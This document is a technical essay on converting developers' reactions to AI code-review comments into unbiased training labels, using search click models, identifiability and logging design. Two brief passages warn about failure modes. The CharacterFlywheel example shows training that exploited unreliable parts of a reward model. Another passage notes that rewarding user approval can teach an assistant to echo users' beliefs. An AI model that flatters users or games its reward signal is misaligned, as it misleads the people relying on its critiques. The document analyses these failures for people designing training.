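# Turning user reactions to AI critiques into unbiased training labels

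## What people's reactions to an AI critique record

AI assistants increasingly check people's work as well as produce it. A critique is a comment in which an assistant points out a fault in someone's work or answer. The person who receives one can act on it, close it, argue with it or leave it alone, and the software usually records the reaction. Companies use these records to judge their assistants and, more and more, to improve them. But a reaction depends on whether the person read the critique, how the assistant worded it and how much the person trusts the tool, as well as on whether the critique was right. Search engine researchers had the same problem with clicks, and some of their methods also work for critiques.

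Code review has the best records. A programmer proposes a change, known as a pull request, and other people comment on it before it merges into the shared code. GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, keeps the comments, replies and later edits. AI tools such as GitHub's Copilot, Cursor's Bugbot and CodeRabbit now write many of the comments.

### One comment, four reactions

*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an exchange about a short function that fetches a record from a server. CodeRabbit commented that the function didn't handle server errors and proposed a few lines to catch and log them. The developer replied, "No error handling intended during this prototype phase." This reply is a rebuttal, meaning that it gives a reason against the critique, even though the critique was accurate. The same comment could have met with acceptance, dismissal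 or silence, and each of these has possible explanations unrelated to the comment's accuracy.

If the developer had accepted the critique, it might have been because the fix was already written and applying it took less effort than thinking about it. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers and found that a ready-to-apply code suggestion was the strongest predictor that developers would resolve a comment. Simple faults are also the easiest to write suggestions for, so the convenience of a ready-made fix may not explain the whole association. The developer might also have accepted the fix in a batch with a dozen others. Cursor's April 2026 release note, *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support*, announced a "Fix All" action that applies multiple fixes at once.

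A dismissal closes the comment and gives no reason. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that project owners can block a merge until every comment is resolved, so a developer in a hurry has a reason to close comments unread. Fatigue is another reason. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 53% of developers reported AI comments that were too wordy or complex, and 39% reported too many of them. Since August 2026, GitHub (2026) has let people pick "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect" when they close a Copilot comment. These options help a good deal because a plain "resolved" mark doesn't show which of the three applies.

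A rebuttal doesn't always dispute that the critique is correct, even though rebuttals look like the most trustworthy of the four reactions. The prototype developer's reply was about timing, and others object that a comment belongs in a different pull request or that they prefer their own style. Lin and colleagues classed 42.0% of 17,500 rejected CodeRabbit comments as valid but at odds with what the developer intended or preferred. A language model did nearly all of the sorting, based on the developers' replies, so the figure reflects what developers said rather than any test of the code.

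Silence is the most common outcome in some logs and the hardest to interpret. The developer may never have opened the review. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics now identify active and passive Copilot code review users* (2026) defines a passive user as someone whose pull request received an automatic review that they did not interact with. Or the developer may have agreed and fixed the fault without touching the comment. Cynthia and colleagues found 15,652 unresolved comments, of which only 1,056 had a reply. They read 470 of those discussions and found that 114 were acceptances that nobody had marked as resolved. It is unknown how many of the comments without a reply were also accepted.

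### Why companies want these reactions anyway

Expert labels are slow to make. Lin and colleagues hand-coded 297 comments and used a language model to code the other 30,776. Users' reactions accumulate without any separate labeling work. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, published in March 2026, reports that Copilot accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the site and leaves about 5.1 comments per review. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's reviewer was handling over 100,000 external pull requests a day by October 2025.

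The people reacting also know things that a hired expert does not, such as that the function was part of a prototype, which nobody outside the project could have known. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) makes the same argument for search clicks, because each user acts on their own judgment of relevance in their own context, and experts can only guess at that judgment.

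Bugbot shows how far the practice has gone. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, describes a system that Cursor released in April 2026. It draws on three signals from each merged pull request:

- reactions to Bugbot's comments, where a downvote marks a finding as not useful;
- replies, in which developers explain what was wrong with a comment;
- comments by human reviewers on problems that Bugbot missed.

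Bugbot uses these to write candidate rules, which are short instructions for future reviews, and keeps evaluating them against new pull requests. A candidate that gathers enough support becomes active and starts to shape reviews, but it can be switched off again if it consistently draws negative reactions. By the time of the announcement, learning was turned on in more than 110,000 repositories (project code collections), and the system had produced more than 44,000 rules. Teams can read, edit and delete their rules, and Cursor's *Bugbot*, the product's documentation, lists an acceptance rate for each one.

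In the announcement, Zhao also draws an inference that the four reactions should make readers wary of. When Bugbot left beta in July 2025, developers had resolved 52% of its reported bugs by the time they merged the code, "indicating the rest were false positives". By that reasoning, the comment on the prototype was a false positive. A rule learned from the reply could keep suppressing warnings about missing error handling long after the prototype had become a product.

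Rules of this kind change an assistant's instructions but not the underlying model. Reactions can also become training data for the model itself. Since April 24, 2026, GitHub has trained its models on interaction data from individual Copilot subscribers unless they opt out. This data includes the outputs they accepted or modified and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Noise, bias and what a model learns from them

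Some errors in reactions are noise. A developer might click the wrong button, or have a bad afternoon and reject a comment they would have accepted the next morning. These errors go in both directions and average out over many observations. Bias goes in the same direction every time, so averaging doesn't remove it, as Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020) point out for clicks in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*. For example, if developers rarely scroll to the last file in a pull request, critiques of that file will get few acceptances no matter how many pull requests we count.

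Two published comparisons rank Copilot and Cursor in opposite orders, and collecting more of either kind of data would not resolve the disagreement. Cynthia and colleagues counted a comment as resolved when someone had marked it so on GitHub, and found rates of 72.9% for Copilot and 67.2% for Cursor. Zhao, writing for Cursor, had a language model judge whether developers had addressed each comment by the time of the merge, and found rates of 46.7% for Copilot and 78.1% for Bugbot, Cursor's reviewer. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because the first Copilot figure covers 45,668 comments, which would put its random error at about 0.2 percentage points if the comments were independent. The difference in definitions may not account for the whole gap, since the two samples also differ in their repositories and dates.

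These errors matter most when reactions are used to train a reward model, which scores outputs so that the scores can be used to train the assistant. The simplest way to build one from reactions is to label every accepted critique 1 and everything else 0. An assistant trained on the scores will then produce more of whatever led people to accept critiques, which may include short comments, easy fixes and a confident tone. *CleanRM* (2026) proves a related result for feedback such as clicks and likes: if the feedback on an item is wrong often enough, training pushes the reward model to memorize the error. *CleanRM* also notes that the error rates generally can't be worked out from the faulty feedback alone, so it adds a small set of clean labels.

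High reward model scores can also hide damage done by training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a social chat product that its developers tuned over 15 versions. For the twelfth, the reward model scored the new answers above the old ones 70.7% of the time on user traffic, well above the usual 50 to 65%, but the depth of user engagement fell by 2.9% in a live test. The developers concluded that they had optimized against unreliable parts of the reward model, and they have since treated an unusually high score as a warning.

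The data also depend on the logging policy, the system that chose which critiques to show, and how, during data collection. Copilot posts no comments in 29% of its reviews, according to GitHub. Trębacz and colleagues chose to let OpenAI's reviewer miss some real faults to reduce false alarms. People can't react to critiques that such systems hold back, so a log gives little evidence of how those critiques would have been received. Bugbot's learned rules make this problem worse, because a rule that stops a certain kind of comment also stops the reactions that might have shown the rule to be a mistake.

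### What search engines worked out first

A click on a search result reflects the result's position on the page as well as its relevance. Eye-tracking studies have documented that people look at the top of the page more than the bottom, so a mediocre result in first place can get more clicks than a good one in eighth. The usual starting point for separating the two effects is the examination hypothesis, under which a user clicks on a result only if they have examined it and judged it relevant. The probability of a click is then the probability of examination times the probability of relevance. *Micro-Browsing Models for Search Snippets* (2018) credits the hypothesis to Richardson and colleagues and its formal version to Craswell and colleagues.

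For critiques, write θ (theta) for exposure, the probability that the user read the critique, and γ (gamma) for validity, the probability that the fault it names is real. The translation is then

P(accept) = θ × γ

If two kinds of critique are right equally often (γ = 0.6), but one appears at the top of the review (θ = 0.9) and the other in the last file (θ = 0.3), developers will accept 54% of the first and 18% of the second. With 100 critiques of each kind, chance might move these figures by four or five percentage points. With 10,000, it might move them by about half a point or less, but the 36-point gap would remain. A reward model trained on raw acceptance would learn to rate the second kind one-third as good as the first.

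The equation also shows how often it would be a mistake to label a critique 0, or "wrong", because nobody accepted it. Among critiques that nobody accepted, the share that were valid is γ(1 − θ) / (1 − θγ), which is 13% for the critiques at the top and 51% for those in the last file. Joachims and colleagues note more generally that the absence of a click does not imply irrelevance. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, arrive at a product of the same form for chatbots. In their model a user copies an answer only if they like it and are also inclined to act on it, and many people are happy with an answer they never copy. Their second factor, though, is the user's inclination to respond rather than whether the user read the answer.

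The borrowed equation assumes that exposure depends on where a critique appears and that validity does not. *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) already loosens the first assumption for search by letting the effect of position vary from query to query. The larger problem is γ, which stands for relevance in search and validity here. The searcher is the best judge of relevance, but the validity of a critique is a fact about the work, and the reader can get it wrong. The reader can also get it right and still say no, as the prototype developer did. The developer had read the comment and the fault was real, so θ and γ were both 1 and the equation predicts certain acceptance. However, people can explicitly refuse a critique, which they can't do with a search result. A reply to the substance of a comment is good evidence that somebody read it, and click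 logs contain no such evidence for skipped results.

The equation leaves out two other effects. The first is presentation, since a critique's wording, length or format can change the user's reaction even when the substance stays the same. The second is trust, which leads users to accept some wrong critiques because they rely on the tool or on how prominently it placed those critiques. Vardasbi and colleagues proved that inverse propensity weighting, the standard remedy for unread items, cannot remove this trust bias.

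This suggests that someone who wants to train on reactions should first choose the property a label should stand for, since validity and usefulness differed in the first example. The next step is to log what people saw, with some randomization in how they saw it, because exposure is hard to reconstruct afterward. One can then use those records to correct for exposure, wording and trust, and afterward read the rebuttals for reasons that acceptance counts leave out. The corrected labels need checking against careful expert verdicts before training starts.

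## Choosing what the training label should mean

A label of 1 on a critique could mean at least four things: the critique is valid, it is useful (acting on it now would serve this user's purposes), the user agrees with it, or the user changed something after reading it. A good critique of an easy fault often meets all four conditions, but other critiques meet only some of them often enough that a model trained on one condition can do badly on another.

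### Four targets and three cases

Google encountered the difficult cases years before language models began reviewing code. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) describes how developers there reacted to warnings from static analysis tools, which search code for known patterns of error.

Teams sometimes choose not to fix a real bug. In May 2009, hundreds of Google engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings from a tool called FindBugs. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%. Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix.

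A false alarm can also lead to a harmless edit. The tool reports an error that isn't there, and the developer rewrites the line anyway because the new version is easier to read.

Finally, a mistaken user can reject a valid point. One of Google's checks warned developers who passed too many values to a function that inserts values into text. The function recognized only the placeholder %s. About once a week, a developer reported that the warning was wrong because they had as many placeholders as values. The warning was right every time, because the developer had used a placeholder that the function did not support.

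| Case | Valid? | Useful now? | User agrees? | User changed something? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real bug the team left alone | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| False alarm, harmless edit | No | Slightly, if the edit helped | Unclear | Yes |
| Valid point, mistaken user | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The answers for validity and change are opposite in every row, so using edits as a stand-in for validity would mislabel all three cases. These are hard cases, and the two will agree more often in ordinary ones. Usefulness is the most debatable column, since a team may be glad to know about a bug it won't fix yet.

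Google chose a measure close to the last column. It counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if developers took no positive action after seeing it, whether or not the warning was correct. This works for deciding which checks to keep running, because ignored warnings take up developers' attention and reduce their trust in the tool. But it would make a poor training label for validity, because the placeholder check would have counted as faulty even though its warnings were correct. Google's engineers rewrote the message to say that the function accepts only %s, and the complaints stopped.

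### When the user has the last word

Search engine researchers rarely had to choose between these targets, because a user's own preference determines whether a page is relevant. If someone searches for "jaguar" because they want a car, a page about the animal is irrelevant to them, and no expert can overrule that. They might misjudge a page from the short description in the results, but not once they have read it. Researchers who build click models can therefore use the user's preference as the target and focus on what makes clicks an inaccurate record of it.

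This is the first borrowed assumption that changes for critiques, because a critique usually makes a claim that is true or false whatever the user thinks. In one exchange that Lin and colleagues reproduce, CodeRabbit warned that some code would keep loading pages of results forever. The developer replied that the server decides whether there is another page, so the loop would end. The developer probably had more information about the server than CodeRabbit did, but the reply is still only evidence about the code, and anyone with access to the server's code could check it.

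Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) treat validity as a separate target in *CRJudgeBench*. Experts checked the technical claims in human-written review comments from popular GitHub projects against the code. They left out comments they couldn't reliably assess and found that 65 of the remaining 829 (8%) were wrong. Checking was so slow that they limited it to ten projects. Language models can't yet replace the experts. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, GLM-5.3, recognized almost all the correct comments but caught only 21% of the incorrect ones, and a model that Pan and colleagues trained for the task caught 38%. Most of the incorrect comments in the benchmark were correct ones that the researchers had altered, for example by reversing a claim, so these detection rates could differ for naturally occurring mistakes.

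On matters of taste, however, the user does have the final say. CodeRabbit offered to condense some repetitive tests of Portuguese holidays into a loop, and the developer replied, "I'd argue that the existing implementation is still human-readable." No expert could show that this was a mistake. Under Google's code review guide, in a copy hosted by Slab, technical facts similarly overrule personal preferences, but the reviewer should accept the author's choice on a point of style if neither the style guide nor the existing code settles it. For these critiques, the user's agreement is the right target, and the comparison with search holds up well.

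Team conventions fall in between, because the team sets them and an individual developer can be wrong about them. *Software Engineering at Google* describes a review process in which another engineer checks that the code does what its author claims, and an owner of that part of the codebase separately decides whether the code is appropriate there.

Some factual claims also depend on what the team wants. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) compared two independently written sets of tests that defined a complete fix for each of the same 12 review comments. The two sets gave the same verdict in 92.8% of assessments. The disagreements were concentrated in three comments that left the intended behavior open, such as whether a function may modify a list that another part of the program passes to it. An expert judging validity therefore needs to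 know what the code is for, which often only the team can explain.

### What developers told CodeRabbit

The CodeRabbit study measured the agreement developers expressed in their replies. Lin and colleagues began with 21,959 public GitHub projects where someone had mentioned CodeRabbit's account in a pull request between the tool's release in September 2023 and the end of September 2025. They kept the 6,356 that were written mainly in one of the ten most popular programming languages and published under a permissive license. They then dropped projects with 20 or fewer pull requests mentioning CodeRabbit's account, to exclude teams that were only trying the tool out. The teams behind the final 239 projects probably view CodeRabbit more favorably than average, since teams that gave up on it early are missing.

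The researchers took the comments that CodeRabbit had attached to particular lines of code in these projects, using only the first comment in each thread. They kept the 31,073 that a developer had answered, fewer than one in ten.

To code the replies, the first author summarized 297 exchanges and grouped them by theme. A second author reviewed the groups, and a third settled disagreements. After two rounds, no new groups appeared. In a trial, GPT-5.1's labels matched the human ones with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.1 then sorted the other replies.

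Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%. The rejection figure may be somewhat high, because the instructions to GPT-5.1 made rejection the default. A reply counted as discussion only if it tagged another person, and as acceptance only if the developer agreed or intended to act. A developer who only asked CodeRabbit to explain a comment would have counted as rejecting it. Opening a ticket to deal with the problem later counted as acceptance, even without an edit.

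Lin and colleagues classed 58.0% of the rejected comments as invalid suggestions: 43.3% were false positives, 10.0% were outside the scope of the pull request and 4.7% were redundant. The rest conflicted with the team's intent or practice. In 23.7% of rejections the developer had deliberately chosen a less than ideal solution, and in 18.3% they preferred their own way of writing the code.

"Invalid" here covers more than factually wrong comments, because a comment can be true but outside the scope of a pull request. Developers gave reasons that did not dispute the fault in 52% of rejections, counting both out-of-scope comments and conflicts with intent or practice. Labeling every rejected comment as factually wrong would therefore leave about half of those labels unsupported, even if developers never made a factual mistake. Google's placeholder check showed that developers do make such mistakes,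 so some of the 7,570 comments classed as false positives may have been correct.

A single acceptance rate also hides differences between kinds of critique. Developers rejected comments about how the code functions and comments about how easy it would be to maintain at nearly the same rate (56.2% and 56.7%), but for different reasons. They rejected 35.1% of the functional comments as invalid and 21.1% for conflicting with intent or practice. For maintainability comments, the figures were 25.1% and 31.6%. A model trained only on acceptance would treat the two kinds as about equally good, even though improving the functional comments takes better analysis of the code and improving the maintainability comments takes a better grasp of what the team wants. Conflicts with intent or practice also grew as a share of rejections, by about 0.3 percentage points a month, so a rejection from 2025 is weaker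 evidence of a false alarm than one from 2023.

Lin and colleagues then tested whether a model could predict rejection before any developer saw the comment. They trained small language models on the replies that GPT-5.1 had sorted and tested them on the 297 that people had classified. The best, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, used the comment and the code change to reach an F1 score of 76%. F1 combines precision, the share of predicted rejections that were real (68%), with recall, the share of real rejections that the model predicted (87%). If developers had rejected the test comments at the overall rate of 56.3%, predicting rejection every time would have scored about 72%. The model had learned something from the replies, but its score would be only about four points above that baseline.

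The researchers propose using such a model to filter out comments that developers would reject. This could suit a team that wants fewer interruptions. But the filter would remove false alarms as well as accurate comments that developers don't want, such as the one about missing error handling in the prototype. An assistant trained to pass the filter would learn to avoid both kinds of comment.

### What a changed line measures

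Other companies ignore the replies and look at what happened to the code. Atlassian, which makes the code-hosting service Bitbucket, filters its AI reviewer's draft comments with a "comment ranker", a small language model that it trained on more than 53,000 of the reviewer's comments. It labeled each comment by whether the author of the pull request later changed the line the comment was about. The ranker scores new comments from 0 to 1, and the reviewer posts those above a threshold that Atlassian chose through live experiments.

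An early version of the ranker learned from about 10,000 comments in a limited number of repositories. When Atlassian extended the reviewer to all its repositories, the share of comments followed by a change to the line fell from about 40% to about 33%. Atlassian retrained the ranker on the larger set of comments, and the share returned to about 40%.

Atlassian treats these labels as ground truth for which comments are worth posting, but they measure only whether the user changed one particular line. The ranker's input is the text of a comment without the code, so it can't check whether the comment is right and can learn only what sort of comment tends to come before an edit. The recovery after retraining shows that the ranker could predict edits in the new repositories, but it isn't evidence that the comments became more accurate, because Atlassian used the same measure for both the training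 labels and the test of success.

Review comments by Atlassian's own engineers lead to a changed line about 45% of the time. In Pan and colleagues' study, experts judged 92% of the human comments they could assess to be correct. These figures come from different projects, but the gap is so large that most of the human comments nobody acted on were probably right.

*BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports both measures for ByteDance's AI reviewer. Up to 75.0% of its comments were correct, but for Go, the company's main programming language, developers changed the flagged line after only 26.7% of the comments they saw. ByteDance removes rules that produce correct comments if developers seldom act on them. This is a reasonable way to make the reviewer more useful, as long as inaction means that a comment wasn't useful. But developers changed the line after 31.5% of comments about spelling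 and only 11.5% of those about SQL injection, a flaw that lets attackers run their own commands on a database. The SQL injection rate is imprecise because those comments were only 0.08% of the total, but few teams would want to train a reviewer to prefer comments about spelling.

Atlassian's figures also vary by type. Goldman, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Types of Code Review Comments Do Developers Most Frequently Resolve?*, sampled 4,000 AI comments from June and July 2025 and counted a comment as resolved if a later commit changed its exact line. The rates were:

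- 43.3% for readability;
- 41.9% for bugs;
- 36.2% for maintainability;
- 28.6% for design.

A language model assigned the types and agreed only moderately with human annotators (kappa = 0.42), so the small difference between readability and bugs may mean little. The lower rate for design is easier to explain because, as Goldman and colleagues point out, design problems often need broader changes, which a developer might make without touching the commented line.

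*Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, by Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues, describes the same difficulty at Amazon. A developer can quickly remove a password written into the code, but replacing a weak encryption method can take months because other systems may rely on it. Counting fixes therefore favors warnings about problems that are easy to fix. It also misses developers who leave the old code alone but follow the advice in their next project.

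A changed line may not contain a repair, either. In Alenezi's example, a function should reject any quantity of zero or less. One edit only reformats the line, and another rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. In simulated code histories, a rule that treated any change to the commented line as a fix marked 73% of the remaining faults as resolved. Alenezi built the histories to include such edits, so the figure is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice.

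In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) hand-checked comments from real projects on files that developers had later changed. The changes at least partly addressed 80% of human comments, 36% of comments from AI tools that comment on specific blocks of code, and 26% of comments from AI tools that comment on whole files. A change somewhere in the file is a looser test than Atlassian's, which requires a change to the commented line. GitHub's "resolved" mark, which Cynthia and colleagues used, doesn't require an edit.

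### Writing the target down

For an assistant meant to find faults, validity is the best main label wherever a critique makes a factual claim. User agreement is a risky substitute because rewarding approval can teach the assistant to repeat what users already believe. Usefulness also matters, but it depends on timing and works better as a separate label, so that a product can hold back a valid critique until the team wants it.

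Before extracting labels from a log, the team should write the target as a sentence that could turn out to be false, such as "The fault this comment describes was present in the version of the code it reviewed, given what the team intended the code to do." A target like "This was a good comment" is too vague. The version matters because later edits can remove a fault or bring it back, and some comments can't be judged without knowing the intent.

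The next step is to decide whose judgment settles the question and which reactions count as evidence.

| Target | Who or what settles it | Reactions that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid (factual claim) | An expert with access to the code, or a test | Rebuttals with a reason that someone can check; closing as "Incorrect"; acceptance, as weaker evidence |
| Valid (team convention) | The style guide or the code's owner | Replies that cite a rule; decisions by the owner |
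| Useful now | The developer or team, at the time | "Won't fix"; replies about timing or scope; ratings |
| User agrees | The user | Acceptance; replies that agree or disagree |
| User changed something | A comparison of the code before and after | Edits, after a check that they address the comment |

Matters of pure taste belong in the row for agreement, so someone has to sort critiques into factual claims, conventions and taste before labeling them. Two people should then separately apply the written definition to three cases: the real bug that the user left alone, the false alarm that led to a harmless edit, and the valid point that a mistaken user rejected. If their labels differ, the definition needs more work.

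The log should have a separate field for each target. In 2009, Guo and Engler described a bug database that worked this way. When developers investigated a warning from the analysis tool Coverity, they recorded whether it was a true bug or a false positive, and the database tracked separately whether they fixed it. A real bug that the team left alone could count as both valid and unfixed. Each field also needs an "unknown" value, so that a missing reaction isn't recorded as a 0.

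## Logging and randomizing how critiques are shown

A separate field for each target doesn't explain why a reaction is missing. Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, their study of an AI reviewer called Kleene. Programmers at the Japanese company GA technologies run Kleene on their own changes before a colleague sees them. In 65 days, it generated 13,287 draft comments and marked 5,590 as withheld. It had no record of showing the other 7,697 to anyone, so the researchers could only assume that developers had a chance to read them.

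The recorded reactions were ambiguous too. In automatic mode, which developers chose for 273 of 942 sessions, Kleene repaired the code itself and logged the comment as "fixed", the same word it used for developers' own repairs. If a developer ended a session early, the comments stayed "pending" whether or not the developer had read them. The company also hadn't held the underlying model constant, so Asada and colleagues couldn't compare models.

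### What to log

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Every critique generated, including withheld ones and the reason for withholding | Without it, nobody can check what the filter removes |
| Placement (inline, collapsed or in a summary), order, and number of files | Exposure depends on all of these |
| Whether the critique came on screen and whether the user expanded it | An unread critique isn't a rejected one |
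| Time in view | A critique can scroll past in half a second |
| Bulk actions and automatic repairs | One click on "Fix All" isn't a dozen separate judgments |
| Later edits, with the version of the code | Users fix faults without touching the comment, and faults can return |
| The user's role | Authors and reviewers read critiques for different reasons |
| Versions of the model and of the display rules | Reactions to different systems shouldn't be pooled by accident |
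| The probability of each placement, if chance decided it | Later corrections need the exact figure |

Knowing where a critique was placed is a poor substitute for a record of what was on screen. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked 106 people to review a change to five files and randomized which of two files with bugs came first and which came last. The first file was on screen for 8.58 minutes on average and the last for 6.09. One of the bugs was a mishandled boundary case. Of the 56 people who had its file first, 34 found it, compared with 18 of the 50 who had it last. Position had no significant effect on whether people found the other bug. Over 70% of participants thought position had made no difference to whether they found either bug, so asking users what they noticed won't replace the log.

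Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, also cite an earlier finding that 44.6% of reviewers depart from the default alphabetical order. In their own data from 330,343 pull requests, each additional file lowered the odds that a given file received any comment by about 8.7%. A file without comments might be correct, or a reviewer might have read it without commenting or missed it.

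Logs of button clicks miss much of what people read. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a tool at Meta that drafts code to address human reviewers' comments. In a randomized trial, changes spent 5.5% longer in review when the tool showed its drafts to reviewers. The reviewers felt obliged to check the drafts, and reviews took longer even when nobody accepted or rejected one. Meta then collapsed the drafts for reviewers but kept showing them to code authors, and a second trial found no significant slowdown. Code authors often copied a draft into their editor instead of pressing "Accept", so Meta began to search the final code for matching lines.

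Later edits need a version number because a repair may not last. In Alenezi's example, a developer fixes a fault by moving a check into a helper function, but someone later edits the helper and the fault returns. In simulated histories, a procedure that stopped checking after the first successful repair missed every such return.

### Two explanations for the same log

Even a detailed log can leave it uncertain whether a developer saw a critique, since it can sit on screen while the developer is away. This becomes a serious problem if the display rules never vary. Suppose a tool always shows severe critiques inline and collapses minor ones, and developers accept 54% of the severe critiques and 18% of the minor ones. Under the equation P(accept) = θ × γ, at least two explanations fit these rates exactly.

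| | Severe, inline | Minor, collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal validity, unequal exposure | 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% | 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% |
| Equal exposure, unequal validity | 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% |

If the first explanation is right, minor critiques are as good as severe ones but people rarely open them, so the assistant should keep writing them. If the second is right, people read minor critiques and most are wrong, so the assistant should mostly stop writing them. Collecting more reactions of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right.

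Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data from the system would be consistent with only one value of it. In the example, neither the validity of minor critiques nor their exposure is identifiable.

Showing a random half of the minor critiques inline would distinguish the two explanations. Developers would accept 54% of those inline critiques under the first explanation and 18% under the second. About 50 critiques in each placement would normally be enough to detect a difference that large, if the reactions were independent.

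The experiment shows that exposure is three times as high inline as when collapsed, but it doesn't determine the absolute level of exposure or validity. Exposures of 0.9 and 0.3 with validity of 60% fit the new data just as well as exposures of 0.6 and 0.2 with validity of 90%. Search engineers can ignore this, because multiplying every relevance score by the same number doesn't change the order of the results. The scale matters for critiques, though, because a validity label is supposed to be a probability. The team could set the scale with expert verdicts on a random sample of the critiques, or with one placement where it knows that nearly everyone reads the comment.

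### Linking the placements

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Matters*, worked out when clicks are enough to recover relevance. Their condition uses a graph with a dot for each position on the results page and a line between two dots if the same item, for the same search, has appeared in both positions. Relevance is identifiable, up to the common scale, if and only if the lines connect all the dots. No item has to appear in every position, because if one item has appeared in positions 1 and 2 and another in positions 2 and 3, all three positions are linked. If the dots form K separate groups, K − 1 well-chosen swaps are enough to join them.

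A missing link can't be detected from how well a model fits the data. Chen and colleagues simulated clicks on positions that fell into two unconnected groups and trained three standard models on them. All three reproduced the click rates almost perfectly, but the correlation between their relevance estimates and the true values was only 0.58 to 0.83. After one swap connected the groups, the correlations rose to between 0.98 and 1.00.

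Swaps into a placement that people rarely use require more observations, because few reactions come back. Linking inline comments that developers accept 54% of the time to a placement with 2% acceptance would take about nine times as many observations as linking them to one with 18%, according to Chen and colleagues' variance formula.

The links also become harder to complete as the team distinguishes more kinds of placement. Chen and colleagues found that a real search dataset with 20,704 combinations of position and result type split into 2,900 unconnected parts. A team should therefore log the display in detail but estimate exposure from a coarser description. For instance, it might assume that developers are equally likely to read the fourth and fifth comments in a list. The error from this assumption depends on how much the two exposures differ.

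### When similar items replace identical ones

Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, studied the same problem in two-tower models, which many companies use to learn from clicks. One part of the model scores an item's relevance from its content, and the other scores the effect of its position. The sum of the two scores is the log-odds of a click (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a click to the probability of no click). Earlier researchers found that these models got worse as the search engine that collected the clicks got better.

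The first possible cause is a shift between the two scores. In the critique example, 54% acceptance corresponds to log-odds of 0.16, and 18% to −1.52. A two-tower model could give both kinds of critique a quality score of 0.16, with a placement score of 0 for inline and −1.68 for collapsed. Or it could give both placements a score of 0 and the minor critiques a quality score of −1.52. Adding 1.68 to the collapsed placement's score and subtracting 1.68 from the quality score of every critique that appears there turns the first solution into the second without changing any prediction.

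Now suppose one critique has appeared in both placements. Any amount subtracted from its quality score must be added to both placement scores, so those two scores can only shift together. If shared critiques link all the placements, directly or through other placements, then all the placement scores can only shift by the same amount, and the modeler rules out that shift by setting one of them to zero.

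Hager and colleagues then proved that the items need not be identical. In most applications the model predicts relevance from features, such as how well the words on a page match the search. If similar items appear in two positions, and the model must give similar items similar scores, then the shifts at the two positions can't differ by much. Writing Δ₁ and Δ₂ for the shifts and x₁ and x₂ for the features of one item from each position, the bound is

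|Δ₁ − Δ₂| ≤ 2L × ‖x₁ − x₂‖

where L limits how steeply the score can change as the features change. As the items become more alike, the right-hand side approaches zero. In simulations with a fixed ranking and no swaps, models that used features recovered the true effects of position. A model with a separate score for each item did not.

Critiques lack this kind of overlap if severity alone decides placement and severity is one of the features, because no inline critique then resembles a collapsed one. A numerical severity score would help, since critiques just above and just below the cutoff would be nearly alike, but the estimate would then depend on the few critiques near the cutoff. Adding features also makes close matches rarer. A deep neural network can give very different scores to items with almost the same features, in which case L is large and the bound is of little use.

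### When the logging policy does harm

The second possible cause is the logging policy. Hager and colleagues proved that the policy has no effect on the estimates if the model is identifiable and correctly specified, meaning that it can match the true probability of a click for every item in every position. The model's errors can then all be zero, so it doesn't matter how often the policy showed each item in each position.

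A misspecified model has to make some errors, and training balances them across the log, giving more weight to placements that the policy used often for an item. If the errors are also related to placement, the estimates move further from the true values.

Suppose an AI reviewer shows a critique inline when its internal confidence score is high, and nobody keeps that score for training. The inline critiques will be better than their text suggests. A model trained without the score will attribute their extra acceptances to placement and overestimate how much more people read inline comments. A correction based on that estimate would undervalue the inline critiques.

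Hager and colleagues simulated this kind of omission by giving the logging policy 136 features and the model only 100. The estimated effects of position were slightly wrong even when the ranking was completely random, and the error grew as the ranking became less random. Weighting each observation by the inverse of the probability that the item would appear in that position removed most of the additional error. The weights had no effect under a fixed ranking, where each item had no chance of appearing anywhere else.

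A team should save every input to its display rules, including the confidence score, and check whether the model's prediction errors differ by placement. Adding display-rule inputs that the model lacks makes it more accurate but can reduce the overlap needed to identify it. Random placement is the most dependable way to get both accuracy and overlap.

### Critiques that appear only once

A popular search result appears thousands of times, often in several positions. An AI reviewer usually writes a critique for one pull request and shows it to one author, so the same critique rarely appears in more than one position.

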